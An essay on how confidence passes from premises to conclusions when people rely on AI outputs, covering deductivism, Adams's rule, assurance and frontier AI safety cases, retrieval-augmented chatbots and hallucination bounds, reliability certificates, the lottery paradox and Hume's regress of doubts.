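If the inference is valid, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability of that can't exceed the sum of each premise's probability of being false, because the sum counts cases where several premises are false more than once.

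Suppose the parent's argument relies on a bridging premise with an uncertainty of 1%, a city record with 2%, and the assumption that nobody swapped the bottles, with 0.5%. If the inference is valid, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of these, 3.5%, whether or not the premises are independent. It may well be lower, since a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. This limit doesn't hold for invalid inferences, such as the one from "the system flagged this sample" to "this sample is bad". The premise there has an uncertainty of zero, because the parent saw the flag, but the conclusion has an uncertainty of 50% for a parent who knows only the town's rates.

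With many premises, the ceiling on the conclusion's uncertainty can be too high to be useful. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, cite the *lottery paradox*, in which each premise of a valid inference is very probable but the conclusion is totally improbable. The case of exactly one false report in 100 has this structure. "Report 1 is true", "report 2 is true" and so on are each 99% probable, but together they entail that all 100 are true, which is false. The premises' uncertainties, 1% each, add up to 100%, so Adams's rule allows the conclusion to be certainly false.

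### The case for stating the premise anyway

Deductivists can accept all of these calculations. Alan Musgrave, a philosopher in Popper's tradition, treats apparently inductive arguments as valid ones with a missing premise, and Leo Groarke defends a similar approach to everyday argument under the name *natural language deductivism*. On Groarke's approach, the premises of a good argument only have to be reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion is then reasonable or plausible too. This is much milder than the deductivism that Stove found in Hume, because it doesn't treat every uncertain conclusion as worthless. (The lottery paradox is a problem for it, though, since a hundred plausible premises can lead to an absurd conclusion.)

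The best argument for deductivism is that people can examine a premise once someone has stated it. "The system flagged the sample, so the sample is bad" gives a critic little to check. Suppose the parent adds that the electrode is sound, that nobody swapped the bottles, and that under those conditions the system doesn't flag good samples. Now the critic can inspect the electrode, ask who labelled the bottles, and check whether any false alarms in past tests occurred under those conditions. If any did, the last premise is false as stated, and the parent has learned something that the original argument left out.

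This advantage depends on which premise one adds. Suppose the premise is "if the system flagged this sample, it is bad." Once the system has flagged the sample, the only way to check that premise is to find out whether the sample is bad. The premise makes the argument valid but gives nobody anything new to investigate. A useful bridging premise has parts that someone can check without already knowing whether the conclusion is true.

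In *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, Kyburg (1996) agrees that one can in principle make an argument valid by putting all of the uncertainty into the premises, but he objects that people don't actually argue this way. He seems to be right about that. A resident who says "these reports are usually right, so this one probably is" has no exceptionless principle in mind. But this objection counts against deductivism only as a description of human reasoning. An engineer could accept it and still find that writing out the missing premise exposes mistakes.

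### Norton's alternative: facts that license an inference

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, agrees that good inductive inferences depend on background facts, but he doesn't think that those facts have to make the inferences valid. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C. So all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C. So all samples of wax melt at 91 °C.

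The inferences about bismuth and wax have exactly the same form. The bismuth inference is so secure that chemistry texts report the melting points of elements from measurements on a few samples, while the wax inference is fragile. Norton explains the difference by pointing out that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. "Wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so there is no corresponding fact about wax. He concludes that inductive inferences are justified by facts about their particular subject and that no universal pattern of good induction exists.

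With the word "generally", the premise is true but the inference about bismuth is invalid. Norton explains in a footnote that some elements, such as sulfur, come in different forms with different melting points. Replacing "generally" with "always" would therefore make the inference valid but the premise false. Anyone who defends an AI output with a general principle about the system faces the same choice between a true premise and a valid inference, if the system has ever been wrong in the relevant way.

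Norton sees a practical benefit in moving the risk from a pattern of inference to a fact. The general reliability of "some, therefore all" is very hard to judge, but a chemist can investigate whether bismuth, like sulfur, comes in several forms, and become more or less confident of the conclusion. Norton's argument is close to the deductivist's point about stating premises, and he writes that he came to his view through work that recasts inductions as deductions with suppressed premises.

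In the limiting case, the licensing fact and the evidence entail the conclusion. Newton proved that if the sun's pull varies as 1/r^n, where r is the distance, a planet's nearly circular orbit will slowly swing round at a rate that depends on n. Astronomers observed that the orbits stayed fixed, so n must be 2. Norton adds that such an inference doesn't remove the inductive risk. People took the risk earlier, when they accepted the general premises. As the bound on bridging premises implies, they can't be surer of those premises, given everything they know, than of the conclusion.

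On Norton's view, the kind of outputs in an AI system's record matters a great deal. Reports from one model of sensor, on water from one source, are probably a bit like samples of bismuth, because the same physical process produces each reading. The category "answers from a chatbot" is probably more like "wax", because it covers arithmetic, case law and medical advice, and a good record on arithmetic gives little reason to expect a good record on case law.

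Norton has to explain how anyone knows the licensing facts. He answers that people learn them by other inductions, which other facts license in turn. He argues that this regress is an ordinary part of science and that nobody has shown it to be infinite or harmful, although he leaves open how it ends. *The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, raises a different objection. On this objection, the central disputes between theories of induction are about what standards and aims induction should have, and the facts of the case don't settle them. The objection has some force for the water system, because two engineers could agree on everything about the sensor and the town and still disagree about whether 400 test samples are enough to rely on.

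### Deductive steps in safety cases

Engineers have turned deductivism into a working method. Before a nuclear plant or a railway signalling system goes into service, its developers may have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that the system is safe. (An *assurance case* is the same kind of argument for any important property, such as security.) The argument is a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

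In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that the steps from subclaims to claims should be deductive wherever possible. The claim in one example is that a test process is sound. The subclaims are that the means of judging the test results is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the engineers tested the software that will actually run. These don't entail the claim, because something else could have gone wrong, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a *side claim* that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process. This makes the step valid, but engineers then have to find evidence for the side claim, much as they look for evidence that they have identified all of a system's hazards.

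This strictness can expose a bad premise. In another example, the evidence is a report that the system "passed N tests". Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. The argument therefore needs the claim that the system passed N tests in succession and had no other failures.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a bridging premise with no evidence behind it. Early in a project, when nobody knows how to complete a step, a software tool could add a side claim that reads "something missing here", and the engineers assert that this claim makes the step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby intend it as a constant reminder of the gap, which is a sensible use. But it shows that a valid step gives little support to its conclusion until someone has examined its premises. In a later report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance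 2.0* (2022), they note that a strict assessment would give zero confidence to such a claim and to every claim that depends on it.

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives two reasons for insisting on deductive steps. First, safety cases are too large for anyone to take in whole, and reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time. Second, nobody can estimate the size of the gap in an inductive step. Some unknown premise would close the gap, and if the engineers knew anything about that premise, they should have included it.

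The second reason is too strong. We can always identify one premise that would close the gap, namely that if the subclaims are true, the claim is true. Given the subclaims, this premise is exactly as probable as the claim. Engineers can estimate that probability where good test data exist, as for the water sensor. But they often don't know a more informative premise that would help them decide where to look for the fault. The first reason seems better, and it doesn't depend on the second.

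Rushby acknowledges that the finished argument is still inductive. His method accepts a claim as a premise once the evidence for it passes some threshold, so all of the doubt lies in assessing the evidence. He expects the objection that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to construct, and replies that the difficulty may just reflect how hard assurance is.

### How confidence shrinks in a large argument

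Even if every premise meets its threshold, the conclusion can be improbable when there are many premises, as in the lottery paradox. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also describe two ways to calculate confidence in the top claim. One multiplies the probabilities of the premises, which assumes independence. The other, the "sum of doubts", is Adams's rule.

They consider a step with three subclaims and a side claim, each 99% probable, and then support each of those four with another step of the same kind, and so on. The results, worked out without rounding between layers, are:

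| Layers of steps | Premises at the bottom | Confidence if premises are independent | Minimum confidence by Adams's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 64 | 53% | 36% |
| 4 | 256 | 8% | 0% |

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that these figures look absurd beside the safety record of modern aircraft, but reply that the calculation is deliberately conservative and ignores, for example, the backup systems that mask small faults. They recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and find weak spots, rather than as real estimates of confidence. They also expect any reasonable estimate to lie between the two calculations, but this isn't mathematically necessary. If all 256 premises tend to be true or false together, for example because one very careful team did all the work, the probability that they are all true could be as high as 99%.

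Bloomfield and Rushby first recommended Adams's rule for steps that are not deductive. This is a mistake, as the flagged sample with an uncertainty of 50% shows. In their later report, they derive the rule for deductive steps, where it holds.

### Safety cases for AI systems

This method is hard to apply to AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers who write an assurance case for an existing system have to discover reasons why it has the claimed properties. They warn that this may be infeasible for systems built with machine learning, which lack the kind of structure and design that could provide such reasons.

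Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on an argument that deploying an advanced AI system would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It is an *inability argument*, meaning it relies on the system not being capable enough to cause the harm. In early 2025, they thought such arguments might be adequate for the systems of the time, but that more capable systems would need other arguments, such as that safeguards keep a dangerous system under control.

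One claim in Barrett and colleagues' example is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Even if each stage takes no longer than promised, the total could exceed seven days if people wait between stages. So they add a side claim that the stages follow one another without delay, which makes the inference valid and gives reviewers something specific to doubt. Further down, the evidence for the shutdown is a successful drill, with a side claim that the drill was representative of real conditions. They then raise the doubt that staff might not follow the protocol under pressure. The deductivist has an advantage here, because nobody can challenge whether a drill was representative until someone has written down that the argument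 depends on it.

The numbers are less encouraging. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues give the three subclaims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If all of the side claims were certain, multiplying these would give 43%, and Adams's rule would guarantee only 30%. They calculate that reaching 95% for this small fragment, which has seven components, would take about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures where the components involve judgements about the future, and a whole safety case has many more of them. (They also write that the sum of doubts assumes independent claims. It doesn't, and the minimum it gives holds however the claims are related.)

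Practitioners are sceptical of such calculations too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively and one viewed them positively. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined proposed methods and found that some could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that they calculate confidence only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound, and that their calculations are conservative. That may avoid some of the implausible results, but the numbers at the bottom of the tree still come from people's judgement.

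Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than one long one. If two valid arguments each have an independent 10% chance of containing a false premise, the claim can be false only if both contain one, which has a probability of 1%. Independence would be hard to establish for AI systems, because the same developer may have run the tests that both arguments rely on.

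## Giving the system verified facts to work from

So far, the parent has added facts to their own argument after the system produced its output. Developers can also give verified facts to the system itself, so that it can work from something better than what it learned in training.

Suppose the town sets up a chatbot for residents and gives it documents that staff have checked, including laboratory results, pipe inspections and the federal rules on lead. A laboratory has found 12 ppb of lead in the parent's sample, and the parent asks whether that exceeds the limit, which is 10 ppb in this example. The documents contain everything the chatbot needs, but it can still get the answer wrong.

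### From the question to the answer

The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a system that learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text and can then answer questions. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model working without documents to a student taking a closed-book exam, and *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) to making the exam open-book. A RAG system typically converts the question into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, searches the collection for documents with similar numbers, and selects a few. The language model then receives the text of those documents along with the question and writes an answer.

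The search can select the wrong document, because text similar to the question may be outdated or about something else. An old EPA page that gives the action level as 15 ppb would match the parent's question about as well as the new one. In a study of AI tools for legal research, Magesh and colleagues asked one tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Another tool, asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. A better search would have required identifying the legal issue first, which is a large part of answering the question.

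With the right document, the model can still misread it. One tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the cited passage only described what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. A model can even misread the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. No document could have supplied a missing fact here, because the word itself settles the answer. (DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably.)

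The model can also add a claim that the documents don't support. One legal tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The town's chatbot might correctly tell the parent that the sample is over the limit and then add that the town will replace the pipe for free.

Finally, a document can conflict with what the model learned in training. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text about a general rule than about an exception to it may follow the general rule when given the exception. Most writing about lead in American tap water probably gives the older figure of 15 ppb, so a model could tell the parent that 12 ppb is within the limit even though its documents include the new rule.

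### Supported and true

Here, a source *supports* an answer if the answer follows from it, whether or not the answer is true. If the laboratory mixed up two bottles, its record may give 12 ppb for a sample that contains 4 ppb. The record then supports the answer "The sample exceeds the limit," even though that answer is false. An answer can also be true but unsupported, as when the chatbot is right about a bad sample but cites a document about a different house.

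Magesh and colleagues therefore grade correctness and grounding separately. An answer is *correct* if it is factually accurate and relevant, and *grounded* if its citations support it. They count an answer as a *hallucination* if it contains a false statement or falsely claims that a source supports something. Some companies use a looser definition. LexisNexis, which sells a legal database, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its links did lead to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited the same famous case in reply to every question would also meet that standard.

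A source can also go out of date after it is verified. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, and then she edits a required field. The record is still true of the earlier draft, but it no longer supports submitting the application. Likewise, a laboratory result from March describes the water in the bottle at that time, but the parent may be asking about the tap in October.

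Alglave and Cousot set out formal conditions under which a system may rely on a claim. They distinguish between accepted knowledge of the subject and facts derived from sources, which may be wrong, incomplete, out of date or inconsistent. The people building the application have to supply the accepted knowledge, and the framework doesn't verify it.

A document guarantees an answer only if the document is true and entails the answer. For "12 ppb" and "the limit is 10 ppb", a simple program could confirm the entailment by comparing the two numbers. But most documents and answers are in ordinary prose, so a person or another language model usually judges the entailment, and either can be wrong. Magesh and colleagues used human graders with legal expertise. When another grader independently assessed 48 of the answers, the two gradings agreed on 85.4%.

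We can work out how much a fallible judge helps. Suppose that 90% of the chatbot's answers follow from its documents, and that the judge approves 95% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 855 that follow and 10 that don't, so the probability that an approved answer follows is

855 / (855 + 10) ≈ 98.8%.

If the document is also 99% likely to be true, Adams's rule adds the two uncertainties, 1.2% and 1%, so the answer is at least 97.8% likely to be true. This is a considerable improvement only if the judge's error rates are right.

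### What happened with legal research tools

The main results of Magesh and colleagues date from spring 2024, so they are out of date as a description of the products. They are still useful because the sellers had made strong claims for retrieval, and the researchers registered their 202 questions in advance to avoid picking ones the tools would fail. The questions covered general legal research, law that varies by place or has recently changed, simple facts about cases, and mistaken assumptions that the tools should correct.

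| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

"Accurate" means both correct and grounded, and "incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations. The last column is calculated from the others, which Magesh and colleagues rounded. The first and third tools look equally safe if we count wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. But nearly half of the full answers from Ask Practical Law AI were wrong, and that is the figure that matters to a lawyer who has received one.

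All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that answered without documents. So retrieval seems to have helped, although the tools may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues don't present their figures as estimates of how often lawyers get wrong answers in ordinary use.

The causes differed between tools, and a single error could have several. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better documents would probably have helped Westlaw's tool much less, because it often had relevant ones already. It also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false, and one false claim was enough for the whole answer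 to count as a hallucination.

### Whether newer models stick to their documents

More recent models are much more capable, but they still don't always use the documents they receive. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how faithfully Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reported what documents claimed. It was faithful about 99% of the time when the claims agreed with what it had learned in training, but only 66.7% of the time when they conflicted. Asking it to reason step by step first lowered those rates to 42.4% and 10.3%, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

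A model that departs from a false document may end up closer to the truth, so low faithfulness isn't always bad. But Claude Sonnet also treated correct claims as suspect when they were counterintuitive. This is a serious problem for anyone who supplies verified facts, because the surprising ones are the most useful to supply. A model would probably have got the others right without help.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), which covers a competition on answering scientific questions, shows the opposite pattern, in which models answer well but draw little on the supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored higher on the official leaderboard than the team's own system, which had extra steps for correcting its retrieval and citations. But the two models did poorly on automated measures of whether the documents supported their answers, and they seem to have answered mostly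 from training. The team's system scored 0.784 out of 1 on one of these measures. GPT-5.5 was very good at picking out the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically didn't come from them.

A reader who trusts such an answer because somebody verified the documents is making a mistake, even if the answer is true, because the answer came from facts that the verification didn't cover. These automated measures are also fallible, but the team read records of the models' work as well and reached the same conclusion.

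### If all the training text were true

Kalai and colleagues prove that verifying the training text isn't enough to guarantee true answers when a *base model* answers from its training. A base model has only learned to imitate its training text and hasn't yet had the further training that makes it a helpful assistant.

They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The model gives each statement a probability of being its next output. Its error rate, err, is the total probability of the statements in E.

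Kalai and colleagues then relate generating statements to the task of classifying them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the same source as the training text and the other half are random picks from E. The model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the proportion of the test that it gets wrong. Then

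err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how far the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold is from their actual share of the source. If the two match, δ is zero, and the model is *calibrated* in a weak sense.

The factor of 2 arises because half the test consists of errors. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model outputs it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid statements that the classifier wrongly rejects also matter, because a calibrated model produces statements below the threshold about as often as the source does. Each valid statement below the threshold gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so if there are few valid statements, most of the probability below the threshold has to go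 to errors.

If a person's birthday isn't in the part of the source that the model learned from, the model has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible statements, of which one is valid. It gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the true one, which makes up half of the test. So err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

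A second result is that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the proportion of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% wrong, because a sample with many one-off facts has probably missed many others. The bound is rough because its full version subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, as well as smaller terms. With a million examples, the 20% minimum falls to about 8%, even for a calibrated model. With 100 million, it is about 18%.

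These bounds are minimums, and a model can do worse for other reasons. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear many times in training text.

Definitions of error also differ. Kalai and colleagues can take E, the set of errors, to be the plausible falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a "fact" is anything that the source of the training text contains. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia would then be a hallucination, because the framework defines facts by whether the source supports them rather than by whether they are true.

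### Systems that can decline to answer

Not every AI system must make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never makes an error. This is consistent with the bound because such a program isn't calibrated and its δ is large. The usual training for base models naturally produces calibration, but later training can change it.

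Declining to answer already greatly reduces errors. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) includes results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. It made about a third as many errors, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

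Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage models to guess, because a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

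The conflict between accuracy and caution also appears in newer models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, and the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Most people who rely on the answers would probably accept that trade, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers penalises it.

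Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail to find the answer. In 2,400 items of FaithEval, a test described in *Thomson* (2026), the document is relevant but lacks the necessary detail, and the right reply is "unknown". In one item, the question is whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the document gives a 2009 figure for driving alone and only a 2015 figure for carpooling. In another 1,500 items, the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the conflict instead of choosing a side. If the town's collection still includes the old EPA page, its chatbot should tell the parent that one document gives 15 ppb and another gives 10. To do this, it has to recognise that the documents don't settle the question, which is another judgement about what they entail.

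## Adding assurances that the system is reliable

A chatbot's documents can all be true while its answer is wrong, so the parent may want an assurance about the system itself. The obvious candidate is a premise such as "99% of this system's reports are true". Developers get such figures by testing a system on cases with known answers. A figure for all reports can hide a much worse one for positive reports, so suppose the parent has a more useful premise: 99% of the system's positive reports from houses like theirs are true. (The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a famous computer-assisted proof in mathematics also depends on a premise about the computer's reliability.)

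### What follows from a reliability figure

If this report is a random draw from that class, it follows that the report is 99% likely to be true, but not that the sample is bad. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives a similar example with coins. If tosses are independent and heads come up half the time, then an eighth of all triples are three heads. This is an ordinary deduction with a conclusion about a frequency. Kyburg distinguishes such deductions from the further step of accepting a conclusion that the premises don't guarantee. The parent takes that step when they move from "99% probable" to "the sample is bad".

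People have good reasons to treat a statement as true when it is only probably true. Kyburg points out that engineers take figures for the strength of materials as given and use them as premises in deductions, although the figures could be wrong. He suggests accepting a statement once its probability passes a threshold that depends on the stakes. Suppose a neighbour's water sample gets a clean report. A filter costs $50, and the neighbour thinks drinking contaminated water would be as bad as losing $500. They should buy the filter only if the chance of contamination is above 10%, so they will do without it whether the report is 95% or 100% likely to be true. For this decision, they can safely treat the report as certain.

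### The lottery paradox

Combining statements accepted in this way can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the threshold is 99%, and a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99% probable, so the rule lets us accept it, along with the same statement about every other ticket. Together, these statements entail that no ticket will win, but one will. This is the *lottery paradox*, which Kyburg published in 1961. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery would create the same contradiction. So does the earlier case of 100 positive reports, exactly one of which is false.

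Kyburg solves this by accepting each statement but not their conjunction. "Tickets 1 and 2 will both lose" is only 98% probable, which is below the threshold, so he would answer a question about both tickets with a probability instead of a plain "yes". On his view, a valid argument commits someone to its conclusion only if they accept the conjunction of its premises. If errors are independent, a utility that treats 20 reports as certain and bases a plan on all of them ignores an 18% chance that at least one is false. Leaving out the probability saves effort, but the parent has to include it again when the stakes rise or when the report becomes one premise among many.

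### Which rate applies to this report

The parent also has to decide whether 99% is the right rate for their report, which is the reference class problem again. The choice between all reports and positive reports was easy because the narrower class had a known rate, but people usually know less about narrower classes.

Suppose the 99% comes from 10,000 tested reports. Only 20 of those came from houses with the parent's combination of pipes and plumbing, and 19 of the 20, or 95%, were true. These houses are more like the parent's, but the 95% depends on a single error. Even if the true rate for such houses were 99%, about 18% of groups of 20 reports would contain at least one error. The parent could reasonably choose a figure between 95% and 99%, but neither the data nor logic determines which one.

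Narrowing the class further eventually leaves only this report. The rate for that class is either 0% or 100%, and anyone who knows which also knows whether the report is true. A reliability figure guarantees an output only when it is 100% for a class that includes the output. The claim that the rate is 100% is then a bridging premise, and it can't be more probable than the output it supports.

The problem arises for people too. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, imagines someone who has solved 95% of their past quadratic equations correctly. To estimate their reliability on a new equation, they could count only past equations with coefficients of a similar size, or only those with the same type of solution. Each choice might give a different success rate.

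In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the problem is especially serious for deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. Training often produces many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. Some domains also have so many kinds of rare event that even a large test set misses most of them. People can rely on a mercury thermometer partly because it exploits a well-understood physical process, but nobody can yet inspect a deep learning model to find out when it will fail. Duede concludes that test results alone can't justify trust in such models, not that the models are unreliable. This seems right for a sensor that moves to a new town, though the problem is less worrying for one that engineers tested last week on the same water.

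### What a certificate can add

Suppose the 99% figure comes with a certificate from a testing company. The parent thinks the certificate is 95% likely to be right. If it is right, a report of this kind is 99% likely to be true, and if it is wrong, 80%. The probability that the parent's report is true is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.9805.

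The parent then gets a second certificate, in which an auditor confirms that the testing company does careful work. This raises the probability that the first certificate is right from 95% to 99%:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.9881.

In general, if the first certificate has probability c of being right, the report has probability 0.80 + 0.19c.

| Probability that the first certificate is right | Probability that the report is true |
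| --- | --- |
| 50% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 98.05% |
| 99% | 98.81% |
| 99.9% | 98.98% |
| 100% | 99% |

Adding more auditors to confirm each other's work can't make the report more than 99% probable. The extra certificates show only whether the 99% figure is right, and a report from a system that is right 99% of the time still has a 1% chance of being false.

A higher reliability figure on the first certificate wouldn't help much either. If the figure were 100%, and the parent still thought the certificate 95% likely to be right, the report would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 99% likely to be true. The remaining doubt would all come from the possibility that the certificate is wrong.

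Kyburg illustrates this point with someone who is 99% sure that a coin lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time. If they are right, the chance of 12 heads in a row is less than 1 in 2,500. Yet he thinks it would make no sense for them to offer odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. In the remaining 1% of cases the coin might have two heads, which would raise the overall chance to just over 1%.

### The tortoise's demand

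Someone might hope to close the gap by adding a premise about the inference itself, such as "this inference is a good one". Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, shows where this leads. Achilles and the tortoise discuss a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.
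- (Z) So those two sides are equal to one another.

The tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to grant this as a further premise, C. The tortoise does, but then doubts that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds that as premise D, and the same thing happens again. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise tells him that several million more are to come.

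Carroll doesn't state the moral of the dialogue. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, write that it drew no response in his lifetime, although philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The usual lesson is that adding a rule of inference to the premises can't replace using it. Z already followed from A and B, so adding C did nothing to strengthen the argument.

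The parent's inference from the 99% rate to "this report is 99% likely to be true" is valid in the same way and doesn't need a premise about its own validity. The inference from the report to "the sample is bad" has a gap, and adding "this inference is a strong one" doesn't close it, because strong inferences sometimes have false conclusions. A chatbot that ends its answer with "every step above is valid" also only gives the reader one more statement to check.

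### Hume's regress of doubts

The tortoise's extra premises leave the support for the conclusion unchanged, but Hume thought that examining one's own reliability steadily weakens a belief. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise*, he argues that the rules of mathematics are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. So anyone who does a calculation should also consider how often they have been right before, which makes the result merely probable. But their estimate of their own reliability could be mistaken too, which is a reason for further doubt, and that doubt involves another fallible judgement, and so on without end. Hume thought that each new doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing is left of it. He didn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs as a result. He took the argument to show that belief depends more on custom and feeling than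 on reason.

If Hume is right, the parent should worry about certificates. Each one depends on somebody's fallible judgement, so endlessly asking who checked the checkers would destroy all confidence in the report.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, a title that borrows Stove's verdict on the argument, give a mathematical reply. Let A be "the calculation is correct" and B a statement that A is probable to some degree. Many philosophers have reconstructed Hume's argument as a multiplication, in which the probability of A is P[A | B] × P[B]. P[B] is in turn the product of two probabilities, and so on. An endless product of numbers such as 0.9 shrinks to zero. But this leaves out the possibility that A is true even though B is false. The correct formula, with ¬B for "B is false", is

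P[A] = P[A | B] × P[B] + P[A | ¬B] × P[¬B].

Peijnenburg and Atkinson suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, and that the same two figures apply at every level above. If B is certain, A's probability is 0.9. If B is uncertain but the statement above it is certain, B's probability is 0.9 and A's drops to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. The table compares the results with those of simple multiplication.

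| Levels of judgement | By multiplication | By the correct formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.833 |
| No end | 0 | 5/6 |

Each new doubt lowers the probability by 0.4 times as much as the previous one (0.4 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.5). The reductions are 0.04, 0.016, 0.0064 and so on, and their total is finite. The limit is the probability p that a further doubt would leave unchanged, so p = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which gives p = 5/6.

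Doubts can even raise the probability of A. With 0.8 and 0.3 in place of 0.9 and 0.5, and each new statement starting at 0.5 instead of 1, the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.575 to 0.5875, approaching 0.6. The effect of each doubt shrinks toward zero as the doubts become more distant. Peijnenburg and Atkinson refer to *Fading Foundations* (2017) for a general proof.

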